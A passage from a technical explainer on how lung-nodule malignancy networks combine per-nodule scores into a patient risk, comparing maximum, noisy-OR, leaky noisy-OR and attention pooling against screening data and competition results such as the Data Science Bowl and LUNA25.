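Outcome labels make the filter unnecessary, because even a nodule that four radiologists disagreed about turned out to be cancer or not. Larger datasets with such labels are now public. The LUNA25 competition released 4,069 low-dose scans with 6,163 nodules, labeled by tissue diagnosis or follow-up. It ranks entries on 468 further cases that the teams never receive.

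## How do several nodule scores become one probability?

The Tsinghua network scores five proposed nodules in each scan but is trained on only one label per patient, so Liao and colleagues needed a rule to combine the five scores into one risk for the patient.

In multiple instance learning, the patient is a bag and the nodules are its instances. A bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. Viola, Platt and Zhang (2005), in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, trace the idea to 1990, when another team trained a network to read handwritten ZIP codes without marking where each digit was.

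A cancer patient's tumor may not be among the five proposals because the detector can miss it. During training, the Tsinghua system also picks its five proposals at random, favoring those with high confidence, so it sometimes leaves out a tumor that the detector found.

### Deriving the noisy-OR

Let P_i be the probability that nodule i is malignant. The patient is free of cancer only if every nodule is benign, and nodule i is benign with probability 1 − P_i. If the nodules are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the patient's risk is whatever remains:

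P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_n)

The noisy-OR calculates the patient's risk as the probability that at least one nodule is malignant, assuming the nodules are independent. If two nodules each have a 50% probability of malignancy, both are benign with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the patient's risk is 75%. Independence means that finding out whether one nodule is malignant would not change the probability for another. This assumption fails if, for example, one tumor has seeded the others.

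The rule comes from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 1989) used it to convert a medical expert system with more than 600 diseases to probabilities. If ten diseases can cause a symptom, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of diseases, and an expert can't estimate the chance of the symptom for each one. If each disease acts independently, ten probabilities are enough, one per disease, because the symptom is absent only if every disease that is present fails to cause it. The rule is called "noisy-OR" because any one cause can produce the effect, as in a logical OR, but doesn't always do so. Heckerman credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the name and the mathematician I. J. Good with describing the assumptions in 1961.

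Heckerman also covered the case in which doctors do not know which diseases the patient has. If disease i is present with probability c_i and, when present, causes the symptom with probability q_i, then:

P(no symptom) = (1 − c₁q₁)(1 − c₂q₂) … (1 − c_nq_n)

The formula for nodules is a special case. A malignant lung nodule is lung cancer by definition, so q_i is 1 and c_i is the nodule's score. The only uncertainty is about which nodules are malignant.

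### The maximum and other rules

A simpler rule takes the highest nodule score as the patient's risk. Liao and colleagues tested this too, and it also gives each nodule its own score. They objected that it ignores every nodule except the top one. If a patient has two nodules at 50%, the rule gives 50%, although a doctor would consider the risk much higher.

The maximum, however, is less sensitive to duplicates than the noisy-OR. If the detector proposes the same 30% nodule twice, the maximum stays at 30%, while the noisy-OR treats the two boxes as separate nodules and gives 51%. The Tsinghua system removes overlapping boxes before scoring, which prevents most such errors.

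Liao and colleagues also tried combining the nodules before scoring them, which they call feature combining. The network represents each nodule as a list of 64 numbers, keeps the largest value at each position across all nodules, and computes a single score from the resulting list. This allows for interactions between nodules but gives no score for each one. The combined list can also mix numbers from different nodules, so it may describe a nodule that does not exist.

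The network that read ZIP codes used another rule, which Viola and colleagues describe. It adds up the odds of the instances and converts the total back to a probability. For two nodules at 50%, the odds are 1 + 1 = 2 and the combined risk is 2/3, or 67%. This is the noisy-OR with the added condition that at most one nodule can be malignant. Newer systems often use attention pooling, in which the network learns how much weight to give each nodule.

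### Adding a leak

All of these rules assume that the cancer is in one of the scored nodules. When it isn't, training attributes the cancer to the nodules that were scored. Liao and colleagues point out that this raises the scores of harmless nodules in cancer patients, and then of similar nodules in everyone else. They therefore added an imaginary nodule to every patient, with its own probability P_d of being malignant:

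P = 1 − (1 − P_d)(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_n)

This is the leaky noisy-OR, and P_d is the leak probability. It accounts for tumors that the detector missed, tumors ranked below the top five, and tumors that became visible only after the scan but led to a diagnosis within the year. The network learns P_d during training, along with its weights.

The leak dates from *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987), which describes a system for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilizing or a warm fall can each keep a tree growing late in the season, which makes it more vulnerable to cold. An expert put the chance of late growth at 10% even without any of these causes, and Henrion added this base rate to cover causes outside the model. The expert had originally estimated eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, while the leaky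 noisy-OR needed only four. For a tree with both late pruning and a warm fall, the expert estimated 90% and the formula gave 91%.

Henrion had to adjust the expert's estimates before combining them. The 80% estimate for late pruning alone already included the 10% base rate, so multiplying the raw estimates would have counted that base rate several times. The Tsinghua formula needs no adjustment as long as P_i is the probability that nodule i itself is malignant. It would need one if P_i were the observed cancer rate among patients with only that nodule, because some of those patients have a cancer elsewhere in the lungs.

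As an illustration, a patient might have three nodules scored at 30%, 10% and 2%, with a leak of 3%. The two blank images that fill the remaining places are assumed to score zero.

| Rule | Calculation | Patient's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 | 30% |
| Added odds | 0.429 + 0.111 + 0.020 = 0.560; 0.560 / 1.560 | 36% |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 | 38% |
| Leaky noisy-OR | 1 − 0.97 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 | 40% |

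The leak adds less than two percentage points here, but it has a larger relative effect on patients at low risk. It would raise a patient's score from 1% to 4%, and no patient can score below 3%. This floor limits the log loss for a missed cancer to −ln(0.03) = 3.5. Without it, the loss for a cancer patient scored at 0.1% would be 6.9. But the leak also increases the loss for every patient without cancer by up to 0.03.

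The leak is the same for every patient, whatever their age, smoking history or scan quality. For a fixed set of nodule scores, it therefore raises every patient's risk without changing how patients rank, so the AUC stays the same. The leak can improve the ranking only by changing what the network learns during training.

### How one label adjusts several scores

The network computes each score from a logit, its counterpart of the total L in the Brock model. Training raises or lowers the logits to make the correct labels more probable. For a patient with cancer, this means increasing ln P. How much nodule i's logit, s_i, affects ln P depends on three rates:

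- P_i changes with s_i at the rate P_i(1 − P_i).
- P changes with P_i at the rate (1 − P)/(1 − P_i), because 1 − P contains the factor 1 − P_i once.
- ln P changes with P at the rate 1/P.

Multiplying them gives the upward push on the logit:

P_i(1 − P)/P = P_i/P − P_i

For a patient without cancer, training increases ln(1 − P), which is a sum of separate terms, one for each nodule and one for the leak. The push on nodule i is −P_i. Viola and colleagues, who used the noisy-OR to train a detector of people in conference videos, write both cases as P_i(t − P)/P, where t is 1 for a positive bag and 0 for a negative one.

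The push for cancer patients has a simple meaning. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that nodule i is malignant, given that the patient has cancer, is:

P(patient has cancer if nodule i is malignant) × P_i / P = P_i / P

The first factor is 1, so the push is the nodule's probability after learning that the patient has cancer minus its probability before. The same holds for a patient without cancer, where every nodule's probability afterwards is zero and the push is 0 − P_i.

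| | Score | Probability if the patient has cancer | Push if cancer | Push if no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule A | 30% | 75% | +0.45 | −0.30 |
| Nodule B | 10% | 25% | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Nodule C | 2% | 5% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Leak | 3% | 7% | +0.04 | −0.03 |

The probabilities in the third column add up to 112% because more than one nodule can be malignant. The maximum rule would adjust only nodule A, by +0.70 if the patient has cancer and −0.30 if not.

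The upward and downward pushes cancel out when the patient's predicted risk is right on average. If 40% of patients with such scans have cancer, the average upward push on nodule A's score is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, and the average downward push is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. If more than 40% have cancer, the scores rise. But only the combined risk has to match the labels, and different sets of nodule scores can produce the same 40%.

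### Explaining away

When one cause accounts for an observation, the other possible causes become less likely. Kim and Pearl (1983), in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, give the example of Mr. Holmes, whose neighbor calls to say his burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The earthquake could have set off the alarm, so a burglary now seems less likely, even though burglaries and earthquakes are otherwise unrelated. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gives a medical example in which evidence for one disease makes a doctor think others less likely, though the patient may have more than one.

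Nodule B in the example starts with a 10% probability of malignancy. If the patient turns out to have cancer, but nobody knows where, that probability rises to 25%. If a biopsy then shows that nodule A is malignant, nodule A fully accounts for the diagnosis and nodule B returns to 10%. If the biopsy instead shows that nodule A is benign, nodule B rises to 69%, because the only other possible causes are nodule C and the leak. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (1993) shows that this competition between causes occurs in every noisy-OR of this kind, with or without a leak.

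Training has no such biopsy results, so it uses nodule A's score as the evidence. In a cancer patient, the higher that score is, the less training raises nodule B's score.

| Nodule A's score | Patient's risk | Nodule B's probability if the patient has cancer | Push on nodule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nodule A | 14% | 69% | +0.59 |
| 30% | 40% | 25% | +0.15 |
| 95% | 96% | 10.4% | +0.004 |

If a patient has an obvious tumor, the cancer label therefore has almost no effect on the other nodules. This is useful because a cancer patient's small scars and lymph nodes are usually as harmless as anyone else's. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) describes the general effect as competition between unlikely causes, which favors the smallest set of causes that explains the observations.

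The competition can also reinforce a mistake. Early in training, the network can't yet tell nodules apart. If all five score 10%, the patient's risk is 41% before the leak, and if the patient has cancer, each nodule gets the same push of 0.14. As Viola and colleagues point out, instances with higher scores then get larger pushes and dominate later training, even if the highest-scoring nodule happens to be benign. Similar nodules in patients without cancer provide the main correction. The Tsinghua team made this mistake less likely by starting from a network that had already learned to detect nodules.

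### When the detector misses the tumor

The same formulas show how much the leak helps. Suppose a patient has cancer but the detector missed the tumor and found only two harmless nodules, scored at 2% and 1%.

| Rule | Push on the 2% nodule | Push on the 1% nodule | Push on the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +0.98 | 0 | no leak |
| Noisy-OR | +0.65 | +0.33 | no leak |
| Leaky noisy-OR, 3% leak | +0.32 | +0.16 | +0.48 |

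Both nodules are benign, so every push on their scores is an error. The maximum puts the whole error on one nodule, while the noisy-OR divides it between the two. A 3% leak removes about half of it. A larger leak would remove more, but it would also weaken the training signal when the tumor is among the five proposals and has a low score. The leak is the same for every scan, so it can't distinguish these two situations.

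Missed tumors were a practical concern because the detector found only 86% of the nodules in its own test. Liao and colleagues also show two cancer patients from the competition whose scans had no significant nodule, and the network gave both a very low risk.

### The 2017 comparison

Liao and colleagues trained a network with each of four rules and compared the results on the competition's 506 test patients, of whom about 153 had cancer.

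| Rule | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Feature combining | 0.4286 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.4185 |
| Maximum | 0.4090 |
| Leaky noisy-OR | 0.4060 |

The leaky noisy-OR did best, but the plain noisy-OR did worse than the maximum, the rule it was supposed to improve on. The plain noisy-OR's lack of a leak term for missed tumors does not easily explain this, since the maximum has no leak term either. Liao and colleagues do not explain the result, and they report one log loss for each rule without a confidence interval.

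A handful of patients could produce differences this small. If a cancer patient's predicted risk goes from 2% to 10%, that patient's penalty falls by ln 5 = 1.61, which lowers the average over 506 patients by 0.0032. One such patient would account for the gap between the leaky noisy-OR and the maximum, four for the gap between the leaky and plain versions, and seven for the gap between the best rule and the worst.

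Training details changed the results by as much as the choice of rule. Across eight training schemes, all with augmentation, the log loss of the leaky noisy-OR ranged from 0.399 to 0.4185. The worst of these results equals that of the plain noisy-OR. Results also vary somewhat between training runs because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Training each rule several times would have shown how much of the difference between rules was due to chance.

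In *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* (2020), Yu, Lee and colleagues reran the ten best systems from the competition. The top five used different designs, yet their log losses on the final test were all between 0.400 and 0.404. The ten systems' ranking on this test correlated only moderately with their ranking on an earlier test of 198 patients (0.39, where 1 would be the same order). Two of the ten had done worse on the earlier test than a model that answers 50% for everyone.

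Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared the two sets of scores in eight medical imaging contests. In five of them, including this one, the evaluation noise was larger than the gap between the winner and the team at the edge of the top 10%.

These analyses somewhat overstate the noise in the comparison of rules. The two competition tests used different patients, and the final one had newer scans with thinner slices. Some participants had also worked out the labels of the earlier test. But all four rules were tested on the same patients, so a patient who is hard to classify raises the log loss for every rule, and the effect mostly cancels out when the rules are compared.

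The noise in these comparisons depends on how differently two networks score the same patient. If the difference in penalty has a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly the effect of scoring a cancer patient at 41% instead of 50%, the standard error of the average difference over 506 patients is 0.2/√506 = 0.009. A gap would then have to exceed about 0.018, or two standard errors, to stand out from chance. The penalty for feature combining is 0.023 higher than for the leaky noisy-OR and 0.020 higher than for the maximum, so it is probably worse than both. The gaps among the other three rules are too small to rank them.

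The leaky version's lead over the plain one could also come from the minimum it sets on each patient's risk. Scoring a few missed cancers at 3% instead of 0.5% would lower the log loss even if the nodule scores were no better. Comparing AUCs would have helped separate the two explanations, since the minimum alone doesn't change how patients are ranked. Liao and colleagues give an AUC only for the leaky noisy-OR, 0.87 on the test patients. With 153 cancers, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.91. At a threshold of 50%, this network classified 81.4% of patients correctly, while calling everyone healthy would have been right for 69.8%.

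A good patient-level result does not guarantee good nodule scores. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested the two rules on audio recordings, where a recording corresponds to a patient and short slices of time correspond to nodules. When the task was only to identify the sounds in a recording, the rules did about equally well. On a measure that combines missed sounds and false alarms, the maximum scored 50.1% and the noisy-OR 49.6%. In a speech recognition test that required locating each speech sound, the maximum had an error rate of 41% and the noisy-OR 92%.

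Wang and colleagues explain the failure by the size of the bags. If a speech sound is scored at only 2% in each of 130 slices, the combined probability is 93%. The prediction for the whole recording then already looks correct, so training does little to raise any single score. Five nodules at 2% each give a patient only 9.6%, but five at 41% each also give 93%. The model can therefore rate a patient as very likely to have cancer while rating each nodule as more likely benign than malignant. The Data Science Bowl's patient labels can't reveal this error.

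## Does the noisy-OR assumption hold for lungs?

The noisy-OR gives the right answer only if a patient's nodules are independent, but nodules in one person share a smoking history and past infections.

Ignoring the links between nodules can cause only a limited error in the patient's estimated risk. If two nodules each have a 10% probability of malignancy, the noisy-OR gives a patient risk of 19%. The true risk is 10% if the nodules are always both malignant or both benign, and 20% if they are never both malignant. For two nodules at 50%, the noisy-OR gives 75%, while the true risk can range from 50% to 100%.

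These limits apply only if each nodule's score is right for this patient, and a score that is right for a lone nodule may be wrong when there are several. Suppose a nodule carries a 10% risk on its own, but two such nodules in the same person carry only 6% each. The patient's risk is then 1 − 0.94² = 12%, well below the 19% obtained by using 10% for both. The Tsinghua network can't make this correction because it scores each nodule from a separate crop. Unless a second nodule lies within the first one's crop, adding it leaves the first score unchanged and can only raise the patient's estimated risk.

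### Several cancers in one person

Data from a Beijing cancer hospital suggest that malignant nodules cluster in the same people. In *Correlation between lung cancer probability and number of pulmonary nodules*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 10,167 people without symptoms who had a screening CT there. Of these, 3,076 had a total of 5,875 noncalcified nodules of 4 mm or more. Pathologists confirmed 119 malignant nodules in 97 people, 18 of whom had two to four.

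If every nodule had the same independent 2% chance of being malignant, we would expect two or three pairs of malignant nodules from the same person. There were 27 such pairs, from the 18 people with more than one tumor. The exact number is somewhat uncertain because the study's breakdown by nodule size includes only 104 of the 119 malignant nodules.

The noisy-OR can tolerate some clustering because it requires nodules to be independent only after accounting for what the scan shows. If a patient has two ground-glass nodules that both look like early cancers, the network can give both a high score, so the scores already reflect the clustering. The noisy-OR becomes inaccurate when nodules are linked in a way that their crops do not show. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much clustering would remain after accounting for each nodule's appearance.

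A nodule can also be a metastasis from a cancer in another organ. It is then malignant, but the patient may not have lung cancer, so the noisy-OR would wrongly count it toward the patient's lung cancer risk.

### More nodules, but not much more cancer

Extra nodules added little to a person's risk in NELSON, a large Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Walter, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between the number of new nodules and lung cancer probability*, followed 705 participants in whom new nodules appeared after the first screening round. Sixty-five of them had lung cancer in a new nodule. The cancer rate was 10% among people with one new nodule and 6% among those with more, a difference that chance could explain.

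The table compares the cancer rates observed in both studies with the rates the noisy-OR would predict if every nodule were as risky as a lone one.

| Nodules | Observed, Wu and colleagues | Noisy-OR | Observed, Walter and colleagues | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 5.6% | 7% | 19% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 3% | 28% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 11% | 8% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 5.1% | 17% | 0% | 49% |

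The last row uses the average number of nodules in each group, about 6.5 and 6.4. Only 55 people in the NELSON data had three or more new nodules, so those percentages are rough. The comparison also exaggerates the error of a real network, because many extra nodules are small and add almost nothing to the total if the network scores them near zero.

The cancer was in the largest nodule in 94 of the 97 cancer patients in the Beijing study, and in NELSON it was the largest or only new nodule in all 65. These findings favor the maximum rule and might explain why it did better than the plain noisy-OR in the Tsinghua team's comparison, if that difference was not due to chance.

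### Risk per nodule and risk per patient

If a person's risk stays about the same however many nodules the scan shows, and usually no more than one is malignant, the risk of each nodule must fall as the count rises. In the NELSON data, 56 of the 551 new nodules that appeared alone were cancer (10%), compared with 9 of the 413 that appeared alongside others (2%). A radiologist assessing one nodule should therefore consider it less likely to be malignant if there are others, even though the patient's overall risk is about the same.

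The Brock model describes the risk per nodule, which is why its count term is negative. Each additional nodule multiplies the odds by e^−0.0824, or 0.92. A nodule with a 10% risk on its own has a 9.3% risk if there is a second one. Combining two such nodules with the noisy-OR gives the patient an 18% risk, slightly below the 19% without the adjustment. In *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model*, Winter, Aberle and Hsu (2019) re-estimated all the model's coefficients on 7,879 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial and found a somewhat stronger count term of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.02), so each additional nodule multiplied the odds by about 0.86.

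Neither version shows whether the patient's overall risk goes up or down. To find out, researchers have to compare people whose most worrying nodules are similar. Walter and colleagues adjusted for the size of the largest new nodule and found that each additional nodule multiplied the odds of cancer by 0.59 (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.95). A person with a 10% risk from a single nodule would have a 6% risk with one more nodule and a 4% risk with two more. The interval is wide, so the real drop could be slight.

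Wu and colleagues found the same pattern among people whose largest nodule was medium-sized (a solid part of 6 to 15 mm or a ground-glass nodule of 8 to 15 mm). Of those with only that nodule, 9.0% had cancer, compared with 4.9% of those with two nodules and 2.7% of those with more than four. They found no such trend among people whose largest nodule was at least 15 mm. In that group, 15 of 47 people with a lone nodule had cancer, as did 5 of 13 with more than four.

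A noisy-OR can reproduce the pattern for medium-sized nodules only if the largest nodule's score drops when others are present. Old infection probably explains the pattern, as with the Brock model's count term.

Using the nodule count can lower the scores of patients who have cancer. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, 63% of the cancer patients with a Brock score below 10% had ten or more nodules, against 30% of the other cancer patients. Going from one nodule to ten lowers a Brock score of 20% to 11%. The low-scoring patients also tended to have smaller nodules without spiculation, so the count was only part of the reason for their low scores.

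The nodule count also depends on the reader or program doing the counting. In the Brock model's Canadian data, nodules averaged 4.1 mm and scans averaged 6.2 nodules, whereas in the data that Winter and colleagues used, the averages were 6.9 mm and 2.4 nodules. If a patient has six nodules and a program ignores the four smallest, the Brock model's odds of cancer for each of the other two rise by 39%. Australia's national screening program uses the Brock model, including its nodule count term, for first scans only, according to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*.

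### One score for two situations

Because the Tsinghua network learns from patient labels, training can correct for the number of nodules, but only on average. Suppose half of all patients have one nodule of a certain kind, with a 10% risk, and the other half have two, with a 6% risk each. The network gives all these nodules the same score because their crops look alike. Training settles on a score of about 7.4%, where the upward and downward adjustments cancel. Patients with one nodule then get an estimated risk of 7.4% instead of 10%, and patients with two get 14% instead of 12%.

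The crops do contain some clues about the rest of the lungs. A cube of 96 voxels per side may include emphysema, scarring or a neighboring nodule. The Radboud network's block, about 5 cm wide, contains less of this. In Dinnessen and colleagues' test, the malignant incidental nodules came from patients with a median of two nodules, and the benign ones from patients with a median of three. That difference is too small to be much use alone, and the researchers excluded patients with more than ten nodules.

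A network could take the number of nodules as an extra input, or process all the crops together before scoring each one. The Tsinghua team's feature-combining rule allowed for interactions between nodules, but it performed worst of the team's four rules, and the competition data had few examples from which to learn those interactions.

### The same leak for everyone

The Tsinghua network uses the same leak probability for every patient, although the chance of a missed tumor, or of one that appears after the scan, varies between patients. A heavy smoker is more likely to develop a new tumor within a year, and a detector is more likely to miss an existing tumor on a scan with thick slices.

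The right leak also depends on the base rate of cancer. Suppose a detector finds nothing suspicious in 10% of patients with cancer and 80% of patients without it. If 26% of patients have cancer, as in the competition's training data, the risk after such a scan is 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.592) = 4.2%. In a screening program where 1% have cancer, it is 0.13%. A leak learned from the competition data would be about 30 times too high for that program.

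One remedy is to calculate the leak separately for each patient:

P_d = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·z))

The term z could be the log odds from a model such as PLCOm2012, and further terms could cover slice thickness or image noise. Training would set a and b along with the other weights. Unlike a constant leak, this one would change how patients rank and so could change the AUC. The Tsinghua team could not have used smoking history this way, because the competition supplied only scans and a yes-or-no label for each patient.

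The gain in ranking might be small. Winter and colleagues tried adding body mass index, smoking status, pack-years and asbestos exposure to the Brock model, and only pack-years helped. Every 25 additional pack-years multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.5. The AUC rose from 0.905 for the original model to 0.914 for the extended, recalibrated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all the participants had smoked at least 30 pack-years, so smoking history might add more in a clinic that also treats people who have never smoked.

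A patient-specific leak would also affect training. If a patient with cancer has one nodule, a tumor scored at 10%, the upward push on its score is 0.69 with a 3% leak and 0.55 with a 6% leak. The network would learn somewhat less from the tumors of heavy smokers, because their higher leak would account for more of their cancers.

### Attention pooling

The system that Ozdemir, Russell and Berlin built at Draper, an engineering laboratory, replaces the noisy-OR with attention pooling (*A 3D Probabilistic Deep Learning System for Detection and Diagnosis*, 2019). One network detects candidate nodules, and another ranks them by how malignant radiologists would probably judge them to be. A final network computes the patient's risk from the top four.

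This final network reduces each candidate to a list h_i of 1,024 features and combines the lists in three steps:

x_i = tanh(W₁h_i)

y_i = e^(w₂·x_i) / (e^(w₂·x₁) + … + e^(w₂·x_k))

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₃·(y₁h₁ + … + y_kh_k) + b))

The first line compresses the features to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The second turns these into one positive attention weight per candidate, with the weights adding up to 1. The third takes the weighted average of the original feature lists and converts it into a probability. Training fits W₁, w₂, w₃ and b to patient labels.

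Let s_i = w₃·h_i + b be the logit the patient would get if candidate i were the only one. Since the weights y_i add up to 1, the patient's logit is y₁s₁ + … + y_ks_k, a weighted average of these single-candidate logits.

As a result, the patient's risk always lies between the lowest and highest single-candidate risks. Two identical nodules at 10% give a combined risk of 10%, whereas the noisy-OR gives 19%. Adding a harmless nodule can lower the patient's risk, which cannot happen with the noisy-OR. For candidates that would give 30%, 10% and 2% on their own, with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the combined risk is 23%. This behavior fits the screening data on nodule counts better than the noisy-OR does, but, like the maximum, it gives a patient with two separate 50% nodules a risk of only 50%.

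Ozdemir and colleagues also tried the noisy-OR, the leaky noisy-OR and log-sum-exp, a smoothed version of the maximum. They report that none worked as well as attention on their data, and that the last two were harder to train because they added settings to tune. They give no figures for this comparison.

On the competition's test patients, the Draper system of Ozdemir and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87, the same as the Tsinghua network. The tie is weak evidence about which pooling rule is better, because the systems differ in many other ways. The Draper team averaged five models and trained on an additional 556 patients from LUNA16, labeled by radiologists' ratings. The Tsinghua team used a single model but marked nodules by hand in the competition scans.

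### What the attention weights mean

An attention weight is a candidate's share of the average and does not measure the candidate's absolute risk. A single harmless nodule gets a weight of 1 if it is the patient's only nodule, while four equally obvious tumors in one patient get 0.25 each. Ozdemir and colleagues call the nodule scores non-probabilistic and suggest reading the weights as relative malignancy scores only when the patient's overall risk is high.

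The single-candidate risk, calculated from s_i, is closer to a nodule score, but it is still a risk for the whole patient because it includes the chance of a cancer elsewhere in the lungs. The leaky noisy-OR puts that chance in a separate term. Training also gives little feedback on s_i for candidates with small weights, so their s_i values may be far off.

The noisy-OR gives a separate probability for each nodule, which a doctor could compare with the Brock threshold of 10% or use to choose a nodule for biopsy. Once the biopsy result is known, the doctor can recalculate the other probabilities. Removing a candidate from an attention network increases the other weights, but this is not the same as updating a probability. However, patient labels alone do not guarantee that the noisy-OR's nodule scores are right.

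### Training on noisier detections

A strict detector proposes fewer false candidates than a lenient one but misses more nodules. Competitions such as LUNA16 reward detectors that find many nodules at low false alarm rates. Ozdemir and colleagues tested whether better detection by this measure also improves diagnosis. They trained the final network three times, once each on candidates from strict, medium and lenient settings, and tested each version at all three. The table gives the AUC on the competition's test patients.

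| False candidates per scan in testing | Trained at 1/8 per scan | Trained at 1 per scan | Trained at 8 per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| 8 | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.869 |

The network trained on the noisiest candidates did best at every setting. It had an AUC of 0.869 when tested at eight false candidates per scan, compared with 0.753 for the network trained at the strictest setting. That gap of 0.116 is much too large to be due to chance, though differences of 0.02 are small for a test with 153 cancer patients.

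Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the gain to the false candidates, which taught the network to recognize harmless structures. A network trained at the strict setting gets few examples of the blood vessels and scars that a lenient detector proposes, and may mistake them for tumors.

The strict setting probably also hurt training. On LUNA16, the detector found 83% of nodules at the strict setting and 96% at the lenient one, so more of the cancer patients in strict training would have had no tumor among their candidates. The network can't learn what a tumor looks like from those patients. This might explain why the leniently trained network also scored higher when both networks were tested on the same strict candidates (0.867 against 0.847).

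Using the strict setting at test time hardly hurt the network trained with the lenient one, even though the detector missed more nodules. The detector performed worst on nodules of 3 to 5 mm, which are rarely cancer. Replacing it with a standard 3D U-Net also made little difference, with AUCs between 0.858 and 0.869 across settings. The choice of training candidates therefore mattered more than the detector's design or its ranking in a detection contest.

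### Missed tumors and scores near zero

In the Draper test, a distinct cluster of cancer patients received scores close to zero, though most did not. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute these errors to the detector finding no visibly malignant nodule in those patients. Some may have had no such nodule, some had a tumor too large for the detector to recognize, and in others the detector missed the nodule.

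The radiologists who marked the LUNA16 scans were told to ignore anything over 30 mm, so a detector trained on those marks can learn to ignore the most dangerous masses. To counter this, Ozdemir and colleagues also ran the detector on a copy of each scan with 2 mm voxels instead of 1 mm, which made a 40 mm mass look like a 20 mm nodule. The final network received the top two candidates from each resolution.

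When the tumor is not among the candidates, the attention network averages the features of the remaining harmless structures and returns a low risk. It can allow for a missed tumor only through the scores it has learned to give harmless candidates. The leaky noisy-OR sets an explicit minimum risk, but that minimum is also low, as in the two missed cancers that Liao and colleagues show. Both systems can therefore give a patient with cancer almost the same score as a healthy person, and a reader can't tell from the score whether the scan is clear or a tumor was missed.

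## How well do the networks separate malignant from benign nodules?

A network's AUC falls when a cancer patient scores as low as a healthy person. Published AUCs for nodule networks range from about 0.6 to 0.99, and the same network can have an AUC near either end of that range depending on which nodules researchers choose for the test.

### Early tests against radiologists

*Deep learning for lung cancer detection on screening CT scans* (Jacobs, Setio and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the best systems from the Data Science Bowl with 11 radiologists on the same 300 scans. Half of the scans came from the competition and half from elsewhere, and 100 of the 300 patients had cancer. The Tsinghua network reached an AUC of 0.877, the other two systems reached 0.902 and 0.900, and the radiologists averaged 0.917. Only the gap between the radiologists and the Tsinghua network was statistically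 significant.

Ardila and colleagues reported that Google's system reached an AUC of 0.944 on 6,716 cases from the National Lung Screening Trial and a similar AUC on 1,139 cases from another source. When six radiologists had only the current scan, the system's false positive rate was 11 percentage points lower than theirs and its false negative rate was 5 points lower. When the radiologists could also see an earlier scan, they did about as well as the system.

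The meta-analysis *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* pooled 17 studies that tested networks on outside data. The average AUC was 0.86 for networks, 0.83 for experienced physicians and 0.79 for formulas such as the Brock model. The confidence intervals for networks and physicians overlap, and the studies selected their patients differently.

### LUNA25

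The LUNA25 competition, described in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026), used harder cases. Teams trained their systems on the competition's public set of nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, about 9% of which were malignant. The organizers then tested the entries on 468 nodules, 5 to 15 mm in size, from the first scans of three European screening trials. They had picked two benign nodules of similar size for every malignant one.

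LUNA25's *Reader Study* then compared the entry with the highest AUC with 65 radiologists on 300 of the 468 nodules, 100 of which were malignant. For each nodule, the radiologists received one scan, the patient's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter. They scored the nodule from 0 to 100 and assigned it to regular screening, a follow-up scan soon, or immediate referral.

The system had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84), and the radiologists averaged 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74). In pairs of one benign and one malignant nodule, the system rated the benign one as riskier 22% of the time, and the average radiologist did so 30% of the time. The organizers also compared them by counting a nodule as positive if a radiologist wanted a follow-up scan soon or an immediate referral. The system classified 12% more malignant nodules correctly at the same specificity as the radiologists,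 and produced 20% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. According to Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026), the system came from a German start-up and outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists.

The organizers chose the winner on the same nodules they then used to compare it with the radiologists, so its score is probably a little too high by chance. If several entries were about equally good, the highest AUC among them might be 0.02 too high, which is much less than the 0.08 gap between the winner and the radiologists. According to the study plan, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, the organizers set out to show only that the best system was no worse than the average radiologist. The plan did not cover how radiologists would perform if they could see a system's score.

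Cancer was also much more common in the test set than it would be in a screening program. One in three test nodules was malignant, compared with about one in 17 among all the 5–15 mm nodules in a pooled analysis of the same three trials. This does not bias the AUC, but a screening program would have many more false alarms for each cancer found than the test set did.

### The same trials without size-matching

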